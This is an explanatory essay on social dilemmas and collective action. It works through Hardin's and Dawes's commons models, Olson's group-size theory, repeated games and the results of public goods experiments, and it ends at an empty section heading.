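# The Game Theory of the Commons: N-Person Dilemmas and Collective Action

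## The commons as a game: three models

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains more by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Defecting means serving oneself at the group's expense, such as by grazing one more animal on a shared pasture or leaving the neighbours to pay for a flood wall. Cooperating means holding back or paying one's share. Economists, political scientists and psychologists study these situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. They apply it to fisheries, forests, irrigation canals, clean air and union dues. Other names for the subject include the tragedy of the commons and the problem of collective action.

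Three games model most commons problems. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects, and defecting is always better for the individual. In the appropriation game, players choose how much to take from a shared resource, and each player's best amount depends on how much the others take. In a threshold game, a shared good is provided only if enough people contribute, so contributing can be in a player's own interest.

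### The herdsman's arithmetic

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add an animal to his herd on a pasture open to all. The herdsman receives all the proceeds from the extra animal, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that harm, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. Hardin concluded that every herdsman would do the same and that together they would ruin the pasture.

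Hardin's arithmetic does not quite work. If the animal brings its owner 1 and does 1 in total damage, the herdsmen as a group neither gain nor lose. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) corrected this in a footnote in *Social Dilemmas*, saying that the damage must be greater than the gain. Hardin plainly had a larger figure in mind, since there would otherwise be no ruin.

Dawes's illustration comes from *The Commons Dilemma Game* (1973). Ten people each own one 1,000-pound bull, and the pasture can just feed all ten. One of them adds an eleventh. Each animal now gets less grass, so every bull drops to 900 pounds and the total weight of cattle falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. The owner who added the bull has two 900-pound bulls instead of one 1,000-pound bull, a gain of 800 pounds, while the other nine owners lose 100 pounds each.

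Let G be what the extra animal is worth to its owner and L the total damage it does, spread evenly over N herdsmen. The owner gains by adding the animal if G is greater than L/N, and the group loses if L is greater than G. A dilemma requires both, so L must lie between G and N times G. With the bulls, G is 900 pounds, L is 1,000 and N is 10. If L is less than G, the owner's selfishness does the group no harm on balance, which is roughly the situation Adam Smith had in mind when he praised the self-interest of butchers and bakers. If L is greater than N times G, the owner's share of the damage is enough to deter him.

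### Two conditions

In game theory, a dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others choose. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If every player has a dominant strategy, the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which every player uses theirs.

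The best-known example has two players. Two bank robbers sit in separate rooms, and the district attorney makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, both serve five years. If neither confesses, both serve one year on a minor charge. Confessing is the dominant strategy, because five years is better than ten and going free is better than serving one. So both confess and serve five years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

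To extend this prisoner's dilemma to any number of players, Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, drew on work by Henry Hamburger and Thomas Schelling. Let m be the number of players who cooperate. Let C(m) be what each cooperator then earns and D(m) what each defector earns. The game is a dilemma if

D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and

C(N) > D(0).

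The first line makes defection dominant. The second makes everyone better off when all cooperate than when all defect, so the equilibrium is what Dawes calls deficient.

Dawes noted that the "m + 1" sometimes confuses people. Suppose that m of the other players are cooperating and I am deciding whether to join them. If I stay out, I earn D(m). If I join, there are m + 1 cooperators and I earn C(m + 1). Comparing D(m) with C(m) would mean comparing my earnings from staying out with those of a player who is already cooperating, which doesn't help me decide whether to join.

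A three-player game with poker chips meets both conditions. Each player holds up either a blue chip, which earns $1, or a red chip, which earns $3 but brings a $1 fine for every player, including the holder. Switching from blue to red earns a player $2 more and adds $1 to their own fines, so red is always $1 better. But if all three hold up red, each earns $3 and pays $3 in fines, ending with nothing instead of the $1 each would have earned if all had held up blue.

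Dawes preferred these conditions to a definition in terms of damage and gain because they only compare what the same person would earn in different cases, without weighing gain against damage. In the pasture, G and L are both in pounds of beef, but it is much harder to weigh a driver's convenience during a pollution alert against a cyclist's lungs. The conditions concern material payoffs, and Dawes added that people with a conscience, or some concern for their neighbours, may cooperate anyway.

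### Giving and grazing

People are tempted to take too much from a shared pasture and to give too little towards a public good. A public good is one that nobody can stop any member of the group from enjoying. Rivalry is the degree to which one person's use leaves less for others, and a pure public good has none. Free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it, is central to the economist Mancur Olson's theory of why groups fail to act.

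Five people can each supply one unit of a pure public good or none. Supplying a unit lowers the giver's payoff by 8 and raises the payoff of all five, including the giver, by 5. A lone giver ends up with −3. If all five give, each ends up with 25 − 8 = 17, for a group total of 85. If nobody gives, everyone gets 0. Yet whatever the other four do, a player always gets 3 more by not giving, because giving adds only 5 to the player's own payoff and subtracts 8.

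With the numbers swapped, grazing cattle on a common brings a rancher a private gain of 8 and causes a loss of 5 to each of the five ranchers, including the one who grazes. Each rancher is again 3 better off by defecting, which here means grazing. All five therefore graze, and each gains 8 but loses 25, for a net loss of 17. They would have lost nothing if they had all stayed off the pasture.

| Number of the other four who cooperate | Give | Do not give | Stay off the common | Graze |
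|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −20 | −17 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −15 | −12 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | −10 | −7 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | −5 | −2 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 0 | 3 |

Each figure in the two grazing columns is 17 less than the matching figure in the giving columns. Subtracting the same amount from all of a player's payoffs cannot change which choice is better, so the two games are the same for a self-interested player. They differ in their starting point. In the giving game, each member of an inactive group misses a gain of 17, while on the common, each member of an overactive group loses 17.

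The name "N-person prisoner's dilemma" can also be taken literally. Dawes, building on a result of Hamburger's, proved that a game with this straight-line pattern of payoffs is identical to one in which each player plays a two-person prisoner's dilemma against every other player at once, making the same choice in all of them. In the two-person version of the giving game, players get 4.25 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.75. Against four cooperators, a player who gives therefore gets 4 × 4.25 = 17, and one who does not gets 4 × 5 = 20, as in the bottom row.

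Experimenters usually let people give any part of a sum of money, in what they call a public goods game. Each of n players has an amount y to split between a private account and a group account whose returns go to everyone. A player who puts g into the group account earns

y − g + a × (total in the group account).

The multiplier a is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each group member, including the contributor, receives for every unit put into the group account. In the five-person game, a contribution of 8 returns 5 to each player, so the MPCR is 5/8, or 0.625.

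Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002) state in *Appropriating the Commons* that such a game is a dilemma when the MPCR lies between 1/n and 1, or between 0.2 and 1 with five players. If it is below 1, the giver loses money on every unit contributed, here 0.375, so a selfish player gives nothing. If it is above 1/n, the group gets back more than the unit contributed, here 3.125, so total earnings are highest when everyone gives everything. There is no dilemma if the MPCR is above 1, because giving profits the giver, or if it is below 0.2, because contributions leave the group worse off.

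### Choosing how much to take

Fishermen and herders usually choose how much to use a resource, and the damage they do seldom rises linearly with use. The standard model of a common-pool resource allows for both facts. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, defines such a resource as one where it is hard to keep users out, as with a public good, and where what one user takes is lost to the rest, as with a private good. Fishing grounds, forests and irrigation systems all qualify. In her version of the model, each user has a fixed amount of time and effort and divides it every day between harvesting the resource and an outside job at a steady wage.

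Call the units of effort tokens. Each token that a user keeps out of the resource earns 5. Each token in the resource earns 23 minus a quarter of the total that everyone has put in, so the return falls as the resource gets crowded. If a user with e tokens invests x of them and the group's total investment is X, the user earns

5(e − x) + x(23 − X/4) = 5e + x(18 − X/4).

The term 5e is what the user would have earned without using the resource. The rest is surplus, and without it there would be no reason to have a fishery.

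The group's surplus is 18X − X²/4, which reaches its maximum of 324 at X = 36. Each token in the resource then earns 14, nearly three times what it would earn outside.

Self-interested users invest more than that. If the others invest Y tokens in total, a user maximizes x(18 − (x + Y)/4) by choosing x = 36 − Y/2. When all eight users do the same, Y is 7x, so x = 8 and total investment is 64. Each token in the resource then earns 7, and the surplus is 64 × 2 = 128, or 39.5% of the possible 324.

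Each user keeps adding tokens until one more would gain only what it earns outside, which happens at 8. Each added token lowers the return on every token in the resource by 0.25. A user with 8 tokens inside therefore loses 2, so a token that earns 7 adds only 5 to that user's total, the same as outside. The other seven users have 56 tokens in the resource and lose 14 between them, but the user deciding whether to add the token doesn't count that loss. Together, the eight users put in so many tokens that the harvest shrinks, from a peak of 529 at 46 tokens to 448 at 64.

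With n users in place of eight, the same steps give each an investment of 72/(n + 1), and the share of the possible surplus that survives is

4n/(n + 1)².

Two users keep 89% of the maximum surplus from the resource, eight keep 39.5%, twenty keep 18% and a hundred keep about 4%. As n grows, the share falls towards zero and total investment rises towards 72 tokens. At 72, a token earns 5 whether it is invested in the resource or outside it, so users are no better off than they would be without the resource.

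The numbers come from a well-known laboratory experiment in Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990), *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*. Falk and colleagues report that the experiment used the outside return of 5 and the same falling return inside, with 10 or 25 tokens per person. The groups of eight came, on average, fairly close to the predicted total.

The idea of a vanishing surplus is older. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, H. Scott Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflected the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent", meaning no surplus. In models of this kind, as Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) describe them, users consider only the average return. As long as a token earns more in the fishery than outside, someone puts another one in, until the surplus is gone.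 Gordon's result is the limiting case of the formula. A fixed group of eight does somewhat better because each member takes into account the damage to their own catch.

Gordon's account also differs from Hardin's on the cause of the problem. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay conceptually flawed because it blames free will in a world of limited carrying capacity, and considers the earlier literature on property rights, especially Gordon's paper, a better guide. The formula supports Karpoff on this point. When n is 1, the surviving share is 100%. A sole owner with enough tokens, facing the same pasture and the same limits, stops at 36 and keeps the whole surplus. The loss can occur only where there are limits, but it comes from the number of people deciding separately. According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, a history of Gordon's model, this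 line of argument led to tradable fishing quotas.

### When defecting does not dominate

A rancher in the all-or-nothing grazing game can decide without knowing anything about the neighbours, but a user in the appropriation game has to consider what the others invest. The user's best investment is 36 tokens minus half of the others' total, so it rises when the others invest less. If the other seven invest 4.5 tokens each, their fair share of the best total for the group, the eighth does best by investing about 20, which earns a surplus of 102.5 instead of the 40.5 that restraint would have brought. If the others invest 8 each, the best reply is also 8, and if they invest 72 between them, the best reply is to invest nothing. Because there is no dominant strategy, the appropriation game is not strictly a social dilemma as defined above, although it also has a deficient equilibrium.

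I would not make too much of the difference, though, because it depends partly on which options are open. 

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if each user can choose only 4.5 or 8 tokens. Choosing 8 then gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. The gain is 24.5 if the others all hold back at 4.5, and about 3 if they all choose 8.

Dawes's example of the bulls is an appropriation game. Dawes wrote that if all ten owners add a bull, everyone ends up with nothing, which is right if each new bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal. But the first owner to add a bull then gains 800 pounds, the second gains 700, the ninth gains nothing and the tenth loses 100, so a self-interested tenth owner would not add one. Dawes fixed the private gain in the formal version of the dilemma. In one example, ten players get $20 each, a defector collects an extra $100, and the group shares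 a $120 fine for each defection. A defector therefore gains a net $88 however many others defect, but if all ten defect, they all get nothing.

Threshold goods depart further from the prisoner's dilemma. Many shared projects, such as a firebreak, yield nothing until contributions reach some minimum. Suppose that each of five people can supply one unit at a cost of 5, and that every unit is worth 4 to everyone, but only once there are at least three. A person who expects no one else to give should not give either. A person who expects exactly two others to give should join them, because the third unit raises that person's payoff from 0 to 12 − 5 = 7. A fourth person would not give, because doing so would lower their payoff from 12 to 11. In equilibrium, either nobody gives or exactly three people give and the other two free-ride. With three givers, the group earns 45 in total, compared with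 75 if all five gave.

If all five people split the cost of every unit equally, no matter who supplies it, a unit costs each person 1 and, past the threshold, brings each person 4. Anyone who expects at least two others to give will then want to give as well. All five giving is an equilibrium and the best outcome for the group. Nobody giving is still an equilibrium too, since a lone giver pays 1 and gets nothing in return. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The difficulty is now whether people are confident that enough others will give.

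In *Institutions Matter*, Cole and Grossman (2008) place Hardin's herders in this last class. Herders can make arrangements with one another that change the payoffs they expect, so in a properly specified model, they argue, defection would not always be dominant. They grant that nothing guarantees the herders will reach a good arrangement. Dawes's arithmetic still holds for a pasture where nobody can change the payoffs.

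Which game fits a given fishery or canal therefore has to be worked out case by case, based on how fast the damage grows with use, whether the good has a threshold, and who bears the costs. Even a well-chosen appropriation game covers only part of what users have to settle. Ostrom lists other problems, including who gets to use which spot and who maintains the works, and their mix differs a good deal between resources.

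## Group size, repetition and Olson's theory of collective action

Until the 1960s, most social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would act on it together, much as individuals act on their own interests. Workers who stood to gain from higher wages would form a union, and farmers who stood to gain from a tariff would lobby for one. Marx's theory of class conflict relied on this assumption, and so did political scientists who saw government policy as the sum of pressures from every interested group.

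Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that self-interest can keep people from acting to further an interest they share. A farmer benefits from the higher price that a tariff brings whether or not he has paid dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the older view, that groups act in their common interest because their members are self-interested, as a fallacy of composition, which is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member.

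### A member's share

Let V be the value of a shared good to the whole group, C its cost, and F one member's fraction of the benefit. That member gains by paying the entire cost if F × V is greater than C. Suppose a $10,000 campaign would win some property owners a tax rebate worth $100,000 in total. Any owner who would receive more than a tenth of the rebate would do better to pay for the campaign alone than to go without it.

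Olson sorted groups by what this comparison implies:

- In a privileged group, at least one member would pay for the good alone. Five equal owners form such a group, since each would receive $20,000. So do fifty owners if one of them holds a fifth of the property.
- In an intermediate group, nobody would pay alone, but members notice whether others are paying. Twenty equal owners would receive $5,000 each. If they split the bill and one drops out, the others each owe about $26 more and may stop paying too. Olson considered the outcome indeterminate.
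- In a latent group, nobody notices. If 100,000 owners would get $1 each, one person's refusal to pay raises everyone else's bill by about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Olson held that such a group will not get the good without coercion or some separate reward.

Even a privileged group usually buys too little of the collective good. An owner with a fifth of the benefit stops spending when another dollar would bring the group less than $5, although the group gains as long as that dollar brings more than $1. Olson added that organizing is also costly, and that larger groups have to spend more on it before they get any of the good.

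Olson offered some evidence from committees. In a large bank, subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while those that did not had 14. This fits his theory but is weak support for it because, according to the bank's secretary, the bank chose small committees when it wanted action and larger ones when it wanted a range of views.

The political scientist Russell Hardin (not Garrett Hardin, who wrote about the herdsmen) put Olson's argument into game theory in *Collective action as an agreeable n-prisoners' dilemma* (1971). He showed that, under Olson's assumptions, latent and intermediate groups both face an N-person prisoner's dilemma and differ only statistically, in how often cooperation occurs.

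Hardin also proved that the outcome in which everyone pays would beat any other feasible outcome in a majority vote. In the five-person contribution game, a unit costs its giver 8 and brings everyone 5, so each person gets 17 if all five give. If only four give, the free rider gets 20 and each giver gets 12, so full contribution wins by four votes to one. With fewer givers, even the free riders get less than 17, so the vote for full contribution is unanimous. People who would not pay voluntarily can therefore have good reason to vote for a tax that binds them all.

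Voluntary pledges do not work as well. Olson considered a scheme that provides the good only if nearly everyone promises to pay. A member whose promise is not needed has no reason to make one, and if the scheme requires everyone to promise, each member can hold out for a bribe.

### Three claims about size

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". This can mean at least three things: that large groups provide none of the collective good, that larger groups provide less of it in total than smaller ones, or that larger groups fall further short of the amount that would be best for them.

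Each of n people has an income of 12 to divide between private spending and a pure public good. Each person's utility, or level of well-being, is their private spending multiplied by the total amount of the public good. If a person gives g and the total is G, utility is (12 − g) × G. Giving a little more costs G in utility, because private spending falls, and brings in 12 − g, because the public good grows. Each person therefore gives until 12 − g = G. Since everyone is alike, G is n times g, and so

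g = 12/(n + 1) and G = 12n/(n + 1).

If the members could make a binding agreement, each would give 6, for a total of 6n.

| Members | Each gives | Total | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 66 |
| 99 | 0.12 | 11.88 | 594 |

In this example, the total provided rises towards 12 as the group grows, but it falls further short of the best outcome. Five people provide a third of the best total, and ninety-nine provide 2%. Each member is still better off in the larger group, with a utility of 100 among five people and 36 alone.

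*Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (Chamberlin 1974) and *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision* (McGuire 1974) established the general result. When others give one more unit, a person in the example cuts their own gift by only half a unit, because the free unit leaves them better off and they spend part of that gain on the public good. Chamberlin calls this the income effect. Olson's book left out the income effect, in effect assuming that people cut back by a full unit. Even on that assumption, the total of a pure public good stays the same, rather than falling, as identical members join.

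Chamberlin found that the total does fall with group size when members crowd one another out. The tax example involved this kind of rivalry, because the rebate was fixed at $100,000 and more owners meant a smaller cheque for each. If the campaign had instead won a cut in the tax rate worth $5,000 to every owner, adding owners would not have changed each one's incentive, because V would have grown enough to offset the fall in the fraction F.

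To add rivalry to the income example, divide what each member enjoys by n raised to a power β, where 0 means no rivalry and 1 means that members split the good like a cake. This does not change how much anyone chooses to give, so the total is still 12n/(n + 1). But with β at 1, each member enjoys only 12/(n + 1), which is 2 in a group of five and 0.12 in a group of ninety-nine. Members get 4n/(n + 1)² of the highest utility they could achieve, the same formula as for the share of the surplus that survives in the appropriation game.

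Even a little rivalry eventually reduces each person's benefit as the group grows. If β is 0.1, the amount each person enjoys rises from 6 for someone alone to a peak of about 8.7 in a group of nine. It is back to 6 in a group of a thousand and keeps shrinking towards zero in larger groups.

Olson granted in a footnote that a large group could get a small amount of a non-rival good, one whose cost did not rise as people joined, but he thought such cases trivial in practice. He also declined to define "small" groups as the ones that succeed, because that would have made his theory true by definition. The claim that large groups provide nothing is therefore empirical and depends on how costs and benefits change as a group grows.

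### Rare volunteers and rising costs

Studies of American riots and campus protests in the 1960s gave sociologists reason to doubt that size was such a handicap. They found that these events were more likely where the aggrieved population, or the student body, was larger. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) explained this by jointness of supply, meaning that a good costs the same however many people enjoy it. For example, passing a law usually takes as much lobbying whether it benefits a thousand people or a million.

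They imagined computer centres that could each join an international network for a fixed fee. Suppose one user in 100 cares enough and has enough money to pay the whole fee. The chance that a centre with n users has at least one such user is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten users, 63% for a hundred, and almost 100% for a thousand.

Larger groups may also need fewer contributors. In another of their examples, users want a $125 program and are willing to give $5 on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy the program. If the amounts vary and a few people would give much more, it takes 15 contributors in a group of 100 but only 7 in a group of 10,000, because the larger group has more big donors.

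Olson's conclusion does hold when cost grows with the number of users. If a department of ten shares a $500 computer terminal, a professor who buys it alone gets a tenth of the use, so the purchase is worthwhile only if the professor values full access at more than $5,000. In a department of a hundred, that threshold rises to $50,000. Oliver and Marwell accept Olson's logic for such goods but think that few public goods are of this kind.

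Their calculation counts the people who would pay if nobody else did, but some of those people may not pay. A thousand users would include ten potential payers on average, each of whom would rather someone else paid. Suppose the fee is half of what the network is worth to each of them, they cannot talk, and each pays with the same probability. In equilibrium, the chance that somebody pays is 75% with two potential payers and only 54% with ten. Olson noticed that a privileged group could fail this way, but he doubted that its members would wait for one another forever. Oliver and Marwell also note that when no big donor can pay alone, the donors have to find each other, which is easier if they already belong to the same social circles.

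Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, challenged Olson even where the benefit is fully rival. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. Effort becomes harder to supply as a person does more of it, just as a fifth evening of campaigning in a week is harder to spare than the first.

Suppose a group competing for a cash prize doubles in size, so each member's share is halved. If the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, each member halves their effort, and the group's total effort and chance of winning stay the same. If the burden rises more steeply, members cut back by less than half and the larger group is more likely to win. When part of the prize is a public good for the group, a less steep rise is enough to give the larger group this advantage. Esteban and Ray show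 that even when a larger group is more likely to win a purely private prize, each member can still expect to gain less.

Their model assumes that the first moment of effort costs practically nothing. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group-Size Paradox Revisited*, replied that taking part also has a fixed cost, such as the time spent learning about a campaign. With enough rivalry, even a small fixed cost can stop a large group from acting.

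In a simpler case without competing groups, each unit of effort brings a group 10 to divide equally, and a person who supplies *a* units bears a cost of *a*²/2. Each of *n* members then supplies 10/*n*, so total effort is 10 whatever the size of the group. But a member's net gain from their own effort is 50/*n*², which is 0.5 in a group of ten and 0.005 in a group of a hundred. If taking part also costs a flat 0.01, nobody in a group of more than 70 will take part, and total effort falls from 10 to zero. If the cost rises more steeply with effort, this still happens, but at a larger group size.

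### Selective incentives

Yet large unions and professional associations do exist. Olson attributed them to selective incentives, private rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Some unions could make membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association's branches helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits, and the association published journals that doctors needed. In his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), Olson adds American farm organizations, which collected most of their dues by deducting them from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies paid to farmers.

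Somebody has to pay for the incentives, and members will not do so just because they want the public good. If they would, the incentives would be unnecessary. Olson's answer was that political influence is a by-product of organizations that sell something people want for themselves and use the surplus to lobby.

This works only if the organization has some advantage over other sellers. Suppose that an association charges each member $100 a year and spends $60 of it on the member's insurance and $40 on lobbying. If another company offers the same insurance for $60, members can leave and still benefit from whatever the lobbying achieves. Olson noted that an organization with no special advantage in a perfectly competitive market would have no money left for lobbying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of early unions, which attracted members with cheap group insurance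 and lost some of that appeal once employers began to provide it.

The by-product theory also implies that the size of a lobby's membership doesn't show how many people agree with it, since doctors who joined for the malpractice defence may have disliked the association's politics. The theory helps explain which groups stay unorganized. Olson points out that the unemployed can hardly make membership of their organization a condition of employment.

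### Large and small members

Members of a group seldom have equal stakes. Olson argued that in small groups there is a "surprising tendency" for members with small stakes to exploit those with large ones. The member with the most to gain buys the good first, and the others then receive it free and have little reason to buy more. He suggested that this could explain why large countries pay a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

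In the income example, suppose one person has an income of 18 and the other 12. Each still gives until their private spending equals the total contributions, which are 10. The richer person gives 8, or 44% of their income, and the poorer gives 2, or 17%. If the richer person's income rises to 24 or more, the poorer gives nothing.

"Exploitation" is a strong word for this, and Olson regretted its moral overtones. With incomes of 18 and 12, both people have 10 left to spend privately and enjoy the same public good, so the richer one pays more but ends up no worse off than the poorer. The pattern also depends on the larger member wanting the good at least as much as the smaller one does. A small country with hostile neighbours may spend a greater share of its income on defence than a large ally does.

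On a commons, by contrast, the burden tends to fall on the smaller users. Suppose two ranchers share a pasture, one with a single herd and the other with three. Each herd earns its owner 8 and costs each rancher 5 in lost grass. If all four herds graze, each rancher loses 20 in grass. The small rancher earns 8 and ends up 12 behind, while the large one earns 24 and ends up 4 ahead. Closing the pasture would leave both at zero, so the large rancher would reject an agreement to do so, even though grazing loses the two a combined 8.

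### Playing more than once

Olson's argument, like the games so far, assumes that each decision stands alone. But neighbours who maintain a canal meet again every year, and if one shirks this year, the others may shirk the next.

In the contribution game with N players, each unit contributed costs the giver c = 8 and gives every player b = 5. Suppose every player contributes until someone fails to, then stops forever. Each player weights the next round by δ relative to the current one, where δ is lower for impatient players and for those who think the game may end soon.

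A player who keeps giving earns Nb − c in every round, which is worth (Nb − c)/(1 − δ) in all. A player who defects earns (N − 1)b once, from the others' gifts, and nothing afterwards. Giving is at least as good if

δ ≥ (c − b)/((N − 1)b).

For five players, the minimum discount factor that sustains giving is 3/20, or 0.15. A player who defects gains 3 now but loses 17 in every later round, so even someone who cares little about the future will keep giving.

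Group size alone does not make cooperation impossible in a repeated game. The threshold falls as the group grows, from 0.6 with two players to about 0.006 with a hundred, because the gain from defecting is always 3 while each extra giver adds 5 to what a defector would lose. If the good is rival, so that each unit brings the group a fixed 25 to split, the threshold rises with group size, but only from 0.15 with five players to 0.31 with a hundred, and it never passes 0.32.

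Mistakes are a more serious problem. The threat works only if a single failure ends all giving, but players can fail by accident. If each player has a 1% chance of accidentally missing a payment in any given round, five players can expect the first miss after about 20 rounds, and a hundred players within the first two. Members of a larger group therefore have less future cooperation to lose by defecting, unless they can tell accidents from defections and forgive the accidents. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, study a repeated game in which members are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute. They find that the incentive to give does not consistently rise or fall as the group grows.

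The political scientist Michael Taylor examined games of this kind at length in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). He concluded that cooperation can be rational for self-interested players, but only if they can observe what the others do, which is harder in a large group. Their only way of responding to a defector is to withhold their own contributions, which hurts only the defector in a two-player game but hurts everyone in a game of five. If one player stops giving and the other four carry on, the free rider gets 20 a round and each giver gets 12. The four can reduce the free rider's payoff to zero by stopping too, but each of them then loses 12 a round. They may well prefer to tolerate the free rider, and a player who expects them to has little reason to give. A penalty that fell only on the defector would avoid this problem, but someone would have to give up some of their own payoff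 to impose it.

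## Experiments without communication or punishment

In theory, a self-interested player in a one-off public goods game contributes nothing. Since the 1970s, experimenters have tested this prediction by paying people to play. In the simplest experiments, players cannot talk to or punish one another.

### A standard session

In *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, Ledyard (1993) describes a typical design. Four students sit at a table with $5 each. Without talking, each puts any part of the $5 into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total contributed and divides it equally among the four, so the MPCR is 0.5. If all four give everything, each goes home with $10. But a student who gives a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back.

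The four players usually give between $8 and $12 of their combined $20, or 40% to 60%. Some give nothing, some give their full $5, and others give an amount in between.

Giving usually falls when the game is repeated. In an experiment that Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas published in 1984, students gave 51% of their tokens in the first of ten rounds and 37% in the last. Most of the decline came from groups with an MPCR of 0.3, where giving fell from 43% to 17%. In groups with an MPCR of 0.75, it fell only from 60% to 57%. Ledyard lists two other experiments with steeper falls, from 50% to 9% and from 68% to 8%.

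Both findings are hard to reconcile with the simple prediction of free riding. Giving nothing is the dominant strategy in a single round, and repetition doesn't change the prediction if everyone knows which round is the last. In round ten, there is no future cooperation to protect, so everyone should defect. Nobody then has a reason to give in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Selfish players who understood this would give nothing from the start. The decline is also puzzling, because the incentives are the same in every round. A selfish player should never give, and a player with a fixed taste for generosity should give about the same amount throughout.

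Andreoni (1988), in *Why free ride?*, tested whether selfish players give early on because they hope others will respond in kind. Groups of five played with an MPCR of 0.5 and 50 tokens per player in each round. "Partners" stayed together for ten rounds, while a computer reshuffled "Strangers" after every round. Partners gave less than Strangers, although the hypothesis predicts that they would give more, because only they could hope to benefit later from encouraging their group. Partners' contributions fell from 48% to 12%, while Strangers' fell from 51% to 24%.

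Contributions also rose again when Andreoni restarted the game, which is hard to explain if players had simply learned that free riding earned them more. Ledyard was cautious about ruling out learning, because Strangers were regrouped every round and may learn more slowly.

### The price of giving and the size of the group

Giving a dollar costs the giver 70 cents when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is 0.3 and 25 cents when it is 0.75. A selfish player gives nothing in either case, but real players give more when giving costs less. In the 1984 experiment, groups of four gave 19% of their endowments at the lower MPCR and 57% at the higher one. Groups of ten gave 33% and 59%.

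Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, also compared groups of four and ten and confirmed that people give less when the MPCR is lower. They found no separate effect of group size, since larger groups gave less only when adding members lowered the MPCR.

In the 1984 experiments, four people with an MPCR of 0.75 and ten people with an MPCR of 0.3 both turned a dollar into $3 for the group. The ten split the $3 more ways, and they gave 33%, compared with 57% for the four. As in Olson's tax rebate, a fixed benefit is shared among more people as the group grows, and here the evidence supports his claim that larger groups fall further short of their best outcome.

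*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. Groups that large would not fit in the researchers' laboratories and were expensive to pay, so most of the 1,908 participants were students who logged in over several days and could earn up to three extra points on a course grade. Small groups that played this way gave about as much as small groups that had played for cash. In three cash sessions, each costing over $900, groups of 40 gave slightly more than groups playing for course credit.

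Groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10 when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.3, but group size made no clear difference when it was 0.75. The large groups gave about as much at an MPCR of 0.3 as at 0.75, but they gave less at 0.03.

These averages understate how much the active players gave. Students who missed a round were counted as giving nothing, and in groups of 100, between 35% and 45% missed each of the later rounds. Average giving was 30% to 40%, so those who took part must have given roughly half their tokens or more.

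But with an MPCR of 0.3, a dollar given in a group of 100 brings the group $30, and the giver gets 30 cents back. Olson worried about large groups in which a member's contribution makes almost no difference to anyone. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues came closer to that case by linking laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together for cash. Each player had €1.20 to divide in each of ten rounds, and eight groups played each version.

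| Group size | MPCR | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong to expect large groups with tiny individual returns to provide nothing. Their conclusion holds for the early rounds, but with an MPCR of 0.02, contributions were close to zero by round ten. The results more clearly contradict Olson's claim that larger groups provide less in total. A hundred people with an MPCR of 0.04 contributed about €27 a round, compared with about €2.60 from eight people with an MPCR of 0.25. Olson also claimed that larger groups fall further short of the best outcome. The group of a hundred gave 23% of the maximum and the group of eight gave 27%, a difference that could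 be due to chance.

To explain the pattern, Weimann and colleagues suggest looking at the gap between the MPCR and 1/N, the point above which giving benefits the group. A larger gap may make it easier to see that everyone gains from cooperating. Groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02 and groups of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06 both have a gap of 0.01, and they gave 13% and 12%. The team came up with this measure after seeing their first results, then tested it in eight more versions of the game. Across all the versions, the gap usually predicted giving better than group size, the MPCR or the other measures they tried.

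### What to hold fixed

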